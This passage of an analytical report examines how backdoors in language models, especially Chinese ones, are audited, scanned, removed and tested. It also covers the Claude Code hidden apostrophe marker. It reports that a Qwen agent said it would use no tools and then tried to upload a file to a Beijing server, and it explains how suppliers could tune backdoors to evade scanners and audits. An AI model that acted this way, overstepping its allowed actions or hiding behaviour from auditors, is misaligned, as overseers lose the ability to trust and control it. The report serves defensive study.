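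Probes have to be running when the trigger arrives, so they are more useful for blocking an attack than for certifying a model before purchase. They also require access to the model's internal activity, which only the supplier has when it hosts the model. The customer would then have to trust the supplier to run the probe and report the results.

### Comparing a model with a reference

A customer who trusts an earlier version of a model, or a similar model from another developer, can look for places where the suspect model differs from it. But legitimate updates also change a model in thousands of ways. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore train the trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the ordinary differences but not the backdoor, because the trigger isn't in those prompts. Any large difference that remains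 points to something unusual.

The researchers tested this on eight backdoored models with 518 groups of ten prompts each. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. No group contained that exact trigger, but the group of prompts about Harry Potter showed the largest difference. An auditor who started with the largest differences would have had a good idea of where to look. But the test was a little easier than a real search, because the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

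The method works much less well when the trigger is a random string, because there are no related topics for an auditor to find by chance. It also assumes that the reference version is clean, so a supplier that had put the same backdoor in last year's version would pass the comparison.

Haselhorst and colleagues examined Chinese models with about seven billion parameters from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out clearly in Alibaba's Qwen but only faintly in DeepSeek's model. The researchers don't claim that anyone installed this behaviour deliberately, because their comparison shows only that it came from the later stages of training. Most differences found this way would not establish intent either.

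Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to resemble the reference. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, but the backdoor worked only 48 percent of the time and misfired on 8 percent of other prompts. In a stronger attempt, the group dropped to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13 percent of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. That is true of this one example, but a damaged backdoor may be good enough for a spy, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed both versions.

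TrojAI's teams developed a method that needs no trusted reference. They distilled the suspect model into several student models and measured how much the students differed from it. This was one of the programme's most successful methods when little data was available. Its success is consistent with the distillation experiments, in which most ordinary backdoors did not pass from teacher to student.

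### Blind audits

In a blind audit, people or AI agents investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. This is closer to a real buyer's position than the methods above, which all look for a particular kind of trace. In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind audit as a game in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Looking back on this work, Haselhorst and colleagues call such audits feasible but labour-intensive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) extended the game to models that deliberately do badly in tests.

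Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test repeatable in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked directly. One of the behaviours was a secret geopolitical loyalty, which is about as close as any published test comes to a model that serves a foreign state. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools.

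The most effective tools used other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts for the suspect model. This is encouraging for customers of hosted models, because sending prompts requires only black-box access. But success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from demonstrations were harder to audit than those that had learned it from documents, and better training against disclosing the behaviour made audits harder still. A supplier could combine demonstrations with this training to make a backdoor harder to find.

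A loyalty that affects only a few conversations gives an auditor much less to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular person or organisation only under a private condition. The researchers gave auditors different amounts of help. At most, they told auditors who the beneficiary was and that the model would give unsafe assistance under certain conditions.

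The researchers checked 20 cases by hand for each model and confirmed the planted behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of cases for models of three sizes. But a clean model with 1.5 billion parameters also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of cases when the prompts were extreme. An auditor who uses extreme prompts can apparently make a model appear loyal to almost anyone, so a suspicious transcript is weak evidence of a backdoor unless a clean model behaves differently when given the same prompts.

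### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Even a good scanner gives mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clean models. If a company scans 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 are clean. The results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
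| Backdoored models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 percent, have a backdoor. A clean result is much more reliable, because only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass, or about 0.1 percent, have one.

A second scanner would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it had the same error rates, a model flagged by both would contain a backdoor about 77 percent of the time. In practice, their errors would probably be related, since a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one scanner may well cause one in another.

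These figures also depend on the guess that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, only about 1 alarm in 560 would be correct. Nobody knows the rate for models from large developers, and a rate measured among anonymous uploads to a public platform would be weak evidence about models from DeepSeek or OpenAI.

Both results become nearly useless if the supplier has tested its backdoor against the scanner. The 90 percent catch rate comes from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade this scanner. Microsoft has published its method in detail, and Khilar has published the code, so a supplier could run such scanners itself and keep changing the backdoor until the model passed. If all 100 backdoored models came from suppliers that did this, the scanner would catch none of them, and all 495 alarms would be false. Of the 9,505 models that passed, 100 would have a backdoor,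 so the buyer's risk would be 1.05 percent, slightly higher than the 1 percent before the scan.

Secrecy helps the defender somewhat, because a supplier can't test its backdoor against a scanner it doesn't know about. A government could therefore keep its best scanner secret, but it would then have trouble convincing anyone else of what it had found. Time also helps if the model's weights are public, though not if the model is hosted. A supplier that published weights in 2026 couldn't have tested them against a scanner invented in 2029.

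### Removing a backdoor

A customer who suspects a model but still wants to use it can try to remove the backdoor without finding it. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor, as the experiments with coding agents showed, but a supplier can design the backdoor to survive it. Targeted latent adversarial training pushes the model's internal activity towards bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway, so the defender doesn't need a prompt that contains the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved removal in the models tested, but that is far from showing that it works in general.

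Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor. It works best when those parts do nothing else, but they often have other functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied backdoors that made models switch languages, focusing on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. The researchers listed the heads that mattered most for the trigger and those that mattered most for producing the language normally. Of all the heads on either list, 18 to 43 percent were on both. Deleting the shared heads to stop an unwanted switch to French would probably make the model's French worse.

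Retraining takes more effort. Selective Amnesia, one of TrojAI's more promising techniques, makes a model forget much of what it has learned and then teaches it the task again from clean data. This is practical for an image classifier with a narrow job, but a language model would have to relearn nearly everything its developer taught it, which few customers could afford. Distilling the model into a new one is cheaper, but the new model is usually less capable, and backdoors designed to survive distillation can pass to it.

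Researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so they can measure whether removal worked by trying the trigger again and counting how often the model misbehaves. If the trigger fails 300 times in a row, they can be 95 percent confident that it now works less than about 1 percent of the time. A customer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that backdoored models also produced harmful answers in response to words other than the planted trigger. A removal method might therefore disable the original trigger but leave these substitutes working, so testing only the known trigger can mislead. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* was also only partly effective, since it suppressed the response to inputs that resembled the trigger but left the real trigger working. Someone checking a repair should try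 many variations of the trigger in different places and repeat the scan that first exposed the backdoor.

A customer who doesn't know the supplier's trigger could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the removal method, and see whether that backdoor disappeared. This would identify methods that don't work. But success would show only that the method removes the kind of backdoor the customer thought of, and the supplier's might be harder to remove. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

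### What each kind of access permits

How much of this a customer can do depends mainly on what the supplier hands over.

| The customer has | Ways to look for a backdoor | Ways to deal with one | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Compare answers across accounts and user names; run blind audits with prompts | Rephrase or filter inputs; restrict the model's tools; change supplier | The supplier can change the model after the test |
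| Open weights | All of the above on a fixed copy, plus scanners, probes and comparison with a reference | All of the above, plus fine-tuning, pruning and distillation | The supplier may have tested the backdoor against known methods |
| Weights and training records | All of the above, plus a search of the training data | All of the above, plus retraining without the suspect data | The supplier may have altered or withheld records |

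A customer of a hosted model can reduce its main weakness by sending the same set of prompts every day. A sudden change in the answers would reveal that the supplier had replaced the model for everyone, but not that it had added a rule for one document or one trigger. A language model's answers also vary at random, so the customer would have to compare averages over many prompts.

Open weights allow far more testing, but the tests require skilled people and substantial computing power. Haselhorst's method requires training a whole reference model for each suspect model, and nobody has shown that it works on models with more than nine billion parameters. A small ministry that downloads a trillion-parameter Chinese model has white-box access but may be able to do little more than prompt it. The ministry would benefit more from a well-equipped laboratory's tests of the same file, provided it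 checked that its copy was identical to the one tested.

Training records are most useful after investigators find a suspicious behaviour and have a candidate trigger, because they can then search the data for it. If they find poisoned examples, the location of those examples in the data suggests whether an outsider or the developer's own staff planted them, which no scan of the weights can show. The records could also clear a supplier by showing that the behaviour came from ordinary examples that nobody had chosen to produce it.

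## Tests of Chinese models in use

DeepSeek has not published the training data for its R1 model, so outsiders can check the model only by studying its weights or its behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the best-known study of its behaviour, reports that R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt named certain places or groups that are politically sensitive in China.

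### The DeepSeek experiment

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. It began every request with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and varied the ending, for example by adding "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The customer was irrelevant to the task, so naming one shouldn't have affected the code. CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the sentence, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

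The tests used the full 671-billion-parameter R1, run from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API couldn't have affected the results. Another language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). As a check, a person graded 85 of the answers, and the grading model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43 percent. CrowdStrike rounds the increase to "almost 50%" and elsewhere writes "up to 50%", which readers could mistake for the share of code that was flawed.

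CrowdStrike asked R1 to write a program to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote secure code when the request named no customer. When the request said the program was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and made errors that would have stopped the program from running, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. R1 also built a website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and an administrators' page but no check on who was logged in, so anyone could read the users' data. The website had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. CrowdStrike picked these examples to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it is.

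R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. It sometimes planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then refused to write it. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but nobody can operate it from outside, and the user sees the refusal at once.

CrowdStrike ran the test on other models, but it describes only two Western ones, a 70-billion-parameter model and a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model, and names neither. It reports how often they wrote flawed code in general, and says that Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong. It doesn't report whether naming Tibet or the Uyghurs made their code worse.

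### How much could be chance

Each version of the sentence produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, and 27.2 percent of 250 is exactly 68, so CrowdStrike apparently counted all of them. Rates from samples this size can easily vary by several points by chance. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 2.5 points for the baseline and 2.8 for the Tibetan customer, which gives √(2.5² + 2.8²), or about 3.8 points, for the difference between them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 points. If mentioning Tibet had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time.

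The result for the Tibetan customer would be fair evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only that customer, but it compared 120 versions with the baseline and gives the exact rate for just one. If the names had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a more than 80 percent chance that at least one version would look this much worse than the baseline. Under a strict correction, which divides the usual 5 percent threshold among all 120 comparisons, the Tibetan customer's rate would have to be about 33 percent to count as significant. CrowdStrike says that Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't describe its test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

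CrowdStrike's data could probably settle this. Its list of names fits a design with 13 named organisations plus every combination of 12 settings and 9 places or groups, counting "none" as an option in each (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). Tibet would then appear in 12 versions, with 3,000 answers in total. If those answers were also 8 points worse on average than the 3,000 from versions that named no place or group, the gap would be more than seven times its standard error, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The published article doesn't make that comparison.

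The judge was wrong about 9 percent of the time, which is more than the difference it measured, but random mistakes would shrink a real difference, not create one. Bias would be a more serious problem. The judge is also a language model, and it might grade code more harshly if it saw that the customer was Tibetan. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the customer's name from the judge.

### Why R1's code might get worse

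If the effect is real, somebody may have planted it. R1's behaviour looks a little like that of the models in *Sleeper Agents*, which wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave a certain year. However, planted triggers usually work far better. Wang and Mannby's model added a vulnerability at least 96 percent of the time with its trigger and never without it, whereas R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19 percent to 27 percent. A spy agency would get about eight more flawed programs in every hundred and wouldn't know which ones they were. Some of the flaws were also useless for spying, such as those that stopped a payment program from running. A saboteur who wanted Falun Gong to use the code would probably not make the model refuse almost half of the group's requests. A careful developer might keep the effect weak so that it could deny planting it, but the data contain no evidence of this.

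CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It favours emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In training R1 to comply, DeepSeek may have unintentionally taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this may have made its code less secure when those words appeared. The refusals show that R1's political training affects how it responds to programming requests, but they don't show that this training causes the security flaws.

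A model could also pick up such associations without any censorship training. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence models' answers about China. It also reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech as to refuse to criticise freer ones, a difference the companies presumably did not intend.

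A third possibility is that R1 writes worse code when the prompt contains something odd or politically charged. Models from both countries react to political labels that shouldn't matter. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model to assess policies, changing only which countries were said to endorse them. The labels clearly affected the assessments, and on a security question Claude Sonnet was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian endorsement. The study tested only policy judgements, so it doesn't show that labels affect code.

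The names CrowdStrike chose make it hard to tell this explanation from the one the company prefers. Six of the eight places and groups are sensitive in Beijing, and the other two are the United States and Islamic State. CrowdStrike included no group like the Kurds or the Catalans, who are politically controversial but of little concern to China. If R1 also wrote worse code for Kurdish customers, Chinese censorship would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also test the base model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1, whose weights are public. If the base model showed the same bias, the cause would more likely be the original training data than anything DeepSeek did later.

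All three explanations are possible, but a planted trigger is the least likely, because it would be so unreliable and so easy to notice.

### The same test on other models

In May 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, ran a similar test on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the customer was a US government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder got 130 percent worse. Of the models from MiniMax and DeepSeek, one got 20 percent worse and the other 5 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Claude improved by 18 percent. Kimi wrote the most secure code overall, ahead of Claude, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

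Kimi's result would be hard to explain if Beijing had told Chinese developers in general to weaken code for Americans. Claude, an American model, also changed its code according to the customer. Booz Allen treats the improvement as a point in Claude's favour, but a foreign customer might describe it as an American model doing its best work for the American government. The customers in Booz Allen's test included a Chinese government agency, but the published results don't give Claude's score for that agency.

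The sample is also much smaller than it first appears. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but because of refusals the firm could grade only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, or seven or eight per model for each of the 27 kinds of customer. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times and gives no margin of error, so the 130 percent figure could come from a handful of bad programs.

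Booz Allen also tested refusals, using pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. For example, it asked for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and for one to detect Russian state hackers. Booz Allen claims in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version "in all cases". But its own refusal rates for such tasks range from 8 percent for DeepSeek to 80 percent for MiniMax, so the claim can't be right. Claude refused 2 percent of these tasks. The selective refusals are still good evidence of political training. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears (2026)* likewise found that Chinese models' refusals depend on China's domestic politics, but its design couldn't establish whether Chinese regulation was the cause.

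Booz Allen recommends a ban on these models in government and critical infrastructure, but says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It states in the appendix to its report that the models "did not generate backdoors".

The security company Hirundo used a better grading method. It had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly for different customers, then attacked each running copy with ready-made exploits instead of using a language model to judge it. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that services for an American defence contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. The Russian news article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) gives the rates as 70 and 59 percent. With 190 services per customer, the true gap could be anywhere from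 about 1 to 21 percentage points.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and says the gap disappeared. This fits CrowdStrike's idea that such gaps are a side effect of political training. But if the altered model still had a true gap of 11 points, a test of the same size would fail to find a significant difference about four times in ten. Hirundo also reports two other gaps, and it uses a different measure or comparison for each of the three, which makes a chance finding more likely. The company sells the treatment and didn't test an American model. The experiment would be worth repeating at another laboratory, since Hirundo has published the altered model.

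Chinese and Western AI models both write a lot of insecure code. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that 18 models produced vulnerable code 38 percent of the time on average in an October 2026 test by the security company Veracode. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that in July, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last of 11 models, but two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, beat several Western ones. A planted vulnerability would be hard to spot among so many accidental ones.

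### The Qwen model that tried to upload a file

The incident that looked most like a backdoor came in October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that competes with Alibaba, was testing Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as an agent and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools. It then examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a short test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. The upload failed because the test machine had no internet connection, but the command would have worked on an ordinary laptop.

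It is unclear whether anyone intended the upload. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments. Outside researchers pointed out in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* that if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Cohere also gave the model the start of a network command to complete, and some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original upload had happened without such prompting, and published the records and a script for repeating the test.

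A practice environment is a more convincing explanation than espionage. The file contained a meaningless test string, and no one has identified a trigger. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions, too rare to be much use for espionage. Alibaba Cloud also rents storage to anyone, so the address alone doesn't show who would have received the file. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. A company that runs 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts, and one of them might involve a real file.

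### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, conducts the US government's tests of Chinese models. By the summer of 2026 it had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese models were behind in performance, cost and security, and that CAISI also found censorship. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight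 months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026)* covers what the model could do for a hacker and does not address whether anyone had tampered with it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Chinese developer, came closest to a test for backdoors. Testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that an agent had to read, then checked whether the agent obeyed them. None of the publicly known attacks they tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 also resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as well as American closed ones.

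A backdoor's trigger could reach an agent in the same way. But CAISI's attacks were texts designed to trick an ordinary model, so a model with a secret trigger could still get a perfect score. The rest of the assessment measured how capable the model was and whether it would help with hacking or answer sensitive questions about biology. A benchmark might set off a backdoor with a very broad trigger, but the testers would probably record a wrong answer without investigating it.

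CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could have looked for a backdoor with a scanner like Microsoft's or by comparing the code the model wrote for different customers. Its assessment describes neither test. CAISI acknowledges that its results don't necessarily apply to the version that Z.ai hosts.

In the Just Security article, a former State Department official calls for testing standards that cover jailbreaks, hijacking, political slant and backdoors, and describes all four as "measurable". The first three can be measured, but no existing scanner can certify that a model has no backdoor.

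### Training out the censorship

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT announced that censorship in a DeepSeek model had not carried over to a new model that CTGT had trained on the DeepSeek model's answers. When researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence of them, while CTGT's model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The company compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

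The headline overstates the experiment's result, because CTGT didn't remove anything from DeepSeek's model. It trained a different model for financial work, and the training questions may rarely have covered subjects that DeepSeek censors. CTGT studied only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship didn't carry over. By contrast, CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often had stronger political biases than R1 itself.

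Hirundo changed the weights of a Chinese model, a version of Qwen. On Hirundo's own benchmark of politically sensitive questions, the share of the model's answers that were censored or followed the Chinese Communist Party's line fell from 89.8 percent to 2.8 percent. An independent test would be more convincing, but the drop is so large that some of it is probably real.

Neither result shows that a customer could remove a backdoor. Censorship is easy to test for and reduce because people know roughly which subjects Beijing forbids. A company can ask about Tiananmen Square, train the model on better answers, and count how many answers improve. A customer can't do the same for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. A model that talks freely about Tiananmen Square could still have a backdoor, and its franker answers might lead customers to trust it more than they should.

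### The public evidence in December 2026

Albergotti wrote in July that no solid evidence had ever supported the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. In August Viola Zhou of Rest of World, a technology news site, reported that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model (cited in Drecksler 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*). This still appears to be true in early December. Luria calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early evidence of backdoors", but neither company claimed to have found one. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee attached a classified annex to their November report, so the government may have information that isn't public.

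The lack of a documented case is limited evidence that none exists, because few people have looked for one. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from China's nine leading AI companies and found published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Western companies also offer Chinese models to their customers, but Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider to have publicly said that it specifically tested one, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones.

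## The hidden marker in Claude Code

For about three months in 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code secretly marked some of the requests it sent, and the mark depended on whether the user seemed to have a connection with China. Anthropic has admitted that it hid the marker on purpose, whereas the tests of Chinese models did not establish that anyone had deliberately hidden something in them.

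### How the marker worked

Claude Code is client software that normally sends its requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. A setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL lets the user send them to a different address. Companies use it to route requests through their own gateways, which can control spending and keep records. Some people in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, use it to connect to resellers, who sell access by passing the requests on under other accounts.

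Each request includes background text that the user doesn't write, called the system prompt. One line of it gives the date, for example "Today's date is 2026-06-30." An independent developer, Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the code that produced this line. It did the following:

1. If the setting was empty or contained Anthropic's own address, the program wrote the line normally and stopped.
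2. Otherwise, it compared the address with a list of internet domains and a list of keywords, and used the result to choose the apostrophe in "Today's".
3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China. If so, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

A second developer, Schmalbach (2026), reported in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that the domain list had 147 entries. The first entry, "cn", matched every address under China's national suffix. Others belonged to large Chinese companies, such as Baidu and ByteDance, or to apparent resellers with names like claude-opus.top. The 11 keywords included "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu", all names of Chinese AI developers.

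Computers store every character as a number, and the standard list of these numbers, Unicode, has several characters that look like an apostrophe. Claude Code used four of them:

| Character | Unicode number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ' | 39 | No match on either list |
| ’ | 8217 | The address matched the domain list |
| ʼ | 700 | The address contained a keyword |
| ʹ | 697 | Both |

Four apostrophe characters and two ways of writing the date make eight combinations, or three bits of information, as the security company Penligent points out in *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*. That is enough to sort requests into groups but not to identify a person. But a long prompt with 33 two-way choices of this kind would have 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) versions, enough to give everyone on Earth a different one.

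When Schmalbach ran the function with the address deepseek.cn and the time zone set to Shanghai, it produced the fourth apostrophe and slashes. With proxyai.com and Berlin, it produced the second apostrophe and hyphens, so users outside China could get a mark too. But a programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN and Anthropic's normal address got no mark. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, is therefore too broad in describing the code as tracking users' locations.

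Anthropic probably put the mark in the prompt because a reseller has to pass the prompt on for the model to work. The reseller's software can replace the account details and delete unfamiliar fields, so that Anthropic sees what looks like an ordinary customer, but a mark in the prompt is likely to get through.

### Why users missed it

Users don't normally see the system prompt. Someone who recorded the full request would have found an ordinary sentence about the date, with an apostrophe that looks nearly the same as the usual one in most fonts. Penligent notes that some logging programs also replace curly apostrophes with straight ones, which would have erased part of the mark from the customer's records. The slashes in the date were easier to see, but people in China often write dates with slashes.

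The code was also hard to find. When the marker first appeared, Claude Code's main file was about 13 megabytes and nearly 17,000 lines long, according to a Chinese-language analysis by ruizhehou (2026), *解包 Claude Code*. Anthropic had compressed the code, replacing meaningful function names with short, meaningless ones. It had also encoded the two lists, so searching the file for "moonshot" would not have found the keyword list.

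The encoding combined each character's number with 91 using XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. The letters "c" and "n" have the numbers 99 and 110, which become 56 and 53, the numbers for "8" and "5", so the entry "cn" became "85". Combining "85" with 91 again restores the original. A second step, base64, rewrote the result in a standard set of letters, digits and symbols. Anyone who read the code could decode the lists, because the key was in the same file.

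The release notes for the version that introduced the marker didn't mention it, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Claude Code has a documented setting that turns off its usage reports. A cautious customer might have relied on this setting, but it probably didn't turn off the marker, because the function that Thereallo published never checks it.

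Thereallo found the function while inspecting a copy of the program for privacy problems. That inspection would have been impossible if the code had run on Anthropic's servers.

### The sequence of events

Schmalbach compared successive versions and found an ordinary date line in 2.1.90 and the marker in 2.1.91. According to ruizhehou's analysis, Anthropic built version 2.1.91 at 21:58 UTC on 2 April. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, later called the marker "an experiment we launched in March". The team may have started work in March and released the code in early April, but Anthropic hasn't explained the discrepancy.

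The marker became public on 30 June, after 89 days. The Decoder credits its discovery to the Reddit user LegitMichel777, while Ars Technica credits Thereallo (see Belanger (2026), *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*). The two accounts describe the same mechanism. Schmalbach confirmed on 30 June that the then-current version, 2.1.196, still contained the marker.

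Shihipar replied on X that the team had been meaning to remove the code for a while and that the next day's release should no longer contain it. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal on 1 July. The first version without the marker is less certain. The website Agentpedia names 2.1.197, released early on 1 July, and the Chinese authorities also treat 2.1.196 as the last affected version. Anthropic's release page for *v2.1.198* gives the same date, so the marker was probably gone by the end of that day whichever version removed it. Malwarebytes noted in *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic still had not published a detailed account by 7 July.

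Alibaba told its staff on 3 July to stop using Claude Code for work. The ban took effect on 10 July, according to the Wall Street Journal (Huang, *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*), though some reports date it to 3 July. An internal memo said the program carried "back-door risks" and was now on a list of high-risk software. Alibaba had another reason to avoid Claude. Anthropic had recently accused Alibaba-affiliated entities of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks, Quartz (2026) reports. A source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal trouble if Anthropic caught its staff breaking the terms of use.

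### The Chinese government's warning

On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database issued a public warning about Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The industry ministry, which also collects vulnerability reports from Chinese companies, runs the database. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, the notice said that the program contained "security backdoor risks, posing a severe threat". The program could allegedly send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent.

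The database was right that the program contained a concealed function and that users had not agreed to it. Its claim about location is roughly right for people who used a custom address, since a time zone narrows down where they are. Its claim about identity is more doubtful, because the mark contained no name, account number or device number. The code that Thereallo published shows that the same part of the request could include the user's email address, so whoever received the request could link the mark to that email address. But the email address was in plain text and was not part of the hidden function.

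According to Global Times, the notice advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to the latest one, which it said no longer contained the backdoor code. It also told organisations to tighten control over their development tools' outside connections, Reuters reported in *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026). The advice suggests that the officials regarded the marker as a limited problem, despite their strong language, because an agency that believed Anthropic was giving American intelligence secret access to Chinese computers would hardly have recommended Anthropic's newest release.

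### Anthropic's explanation

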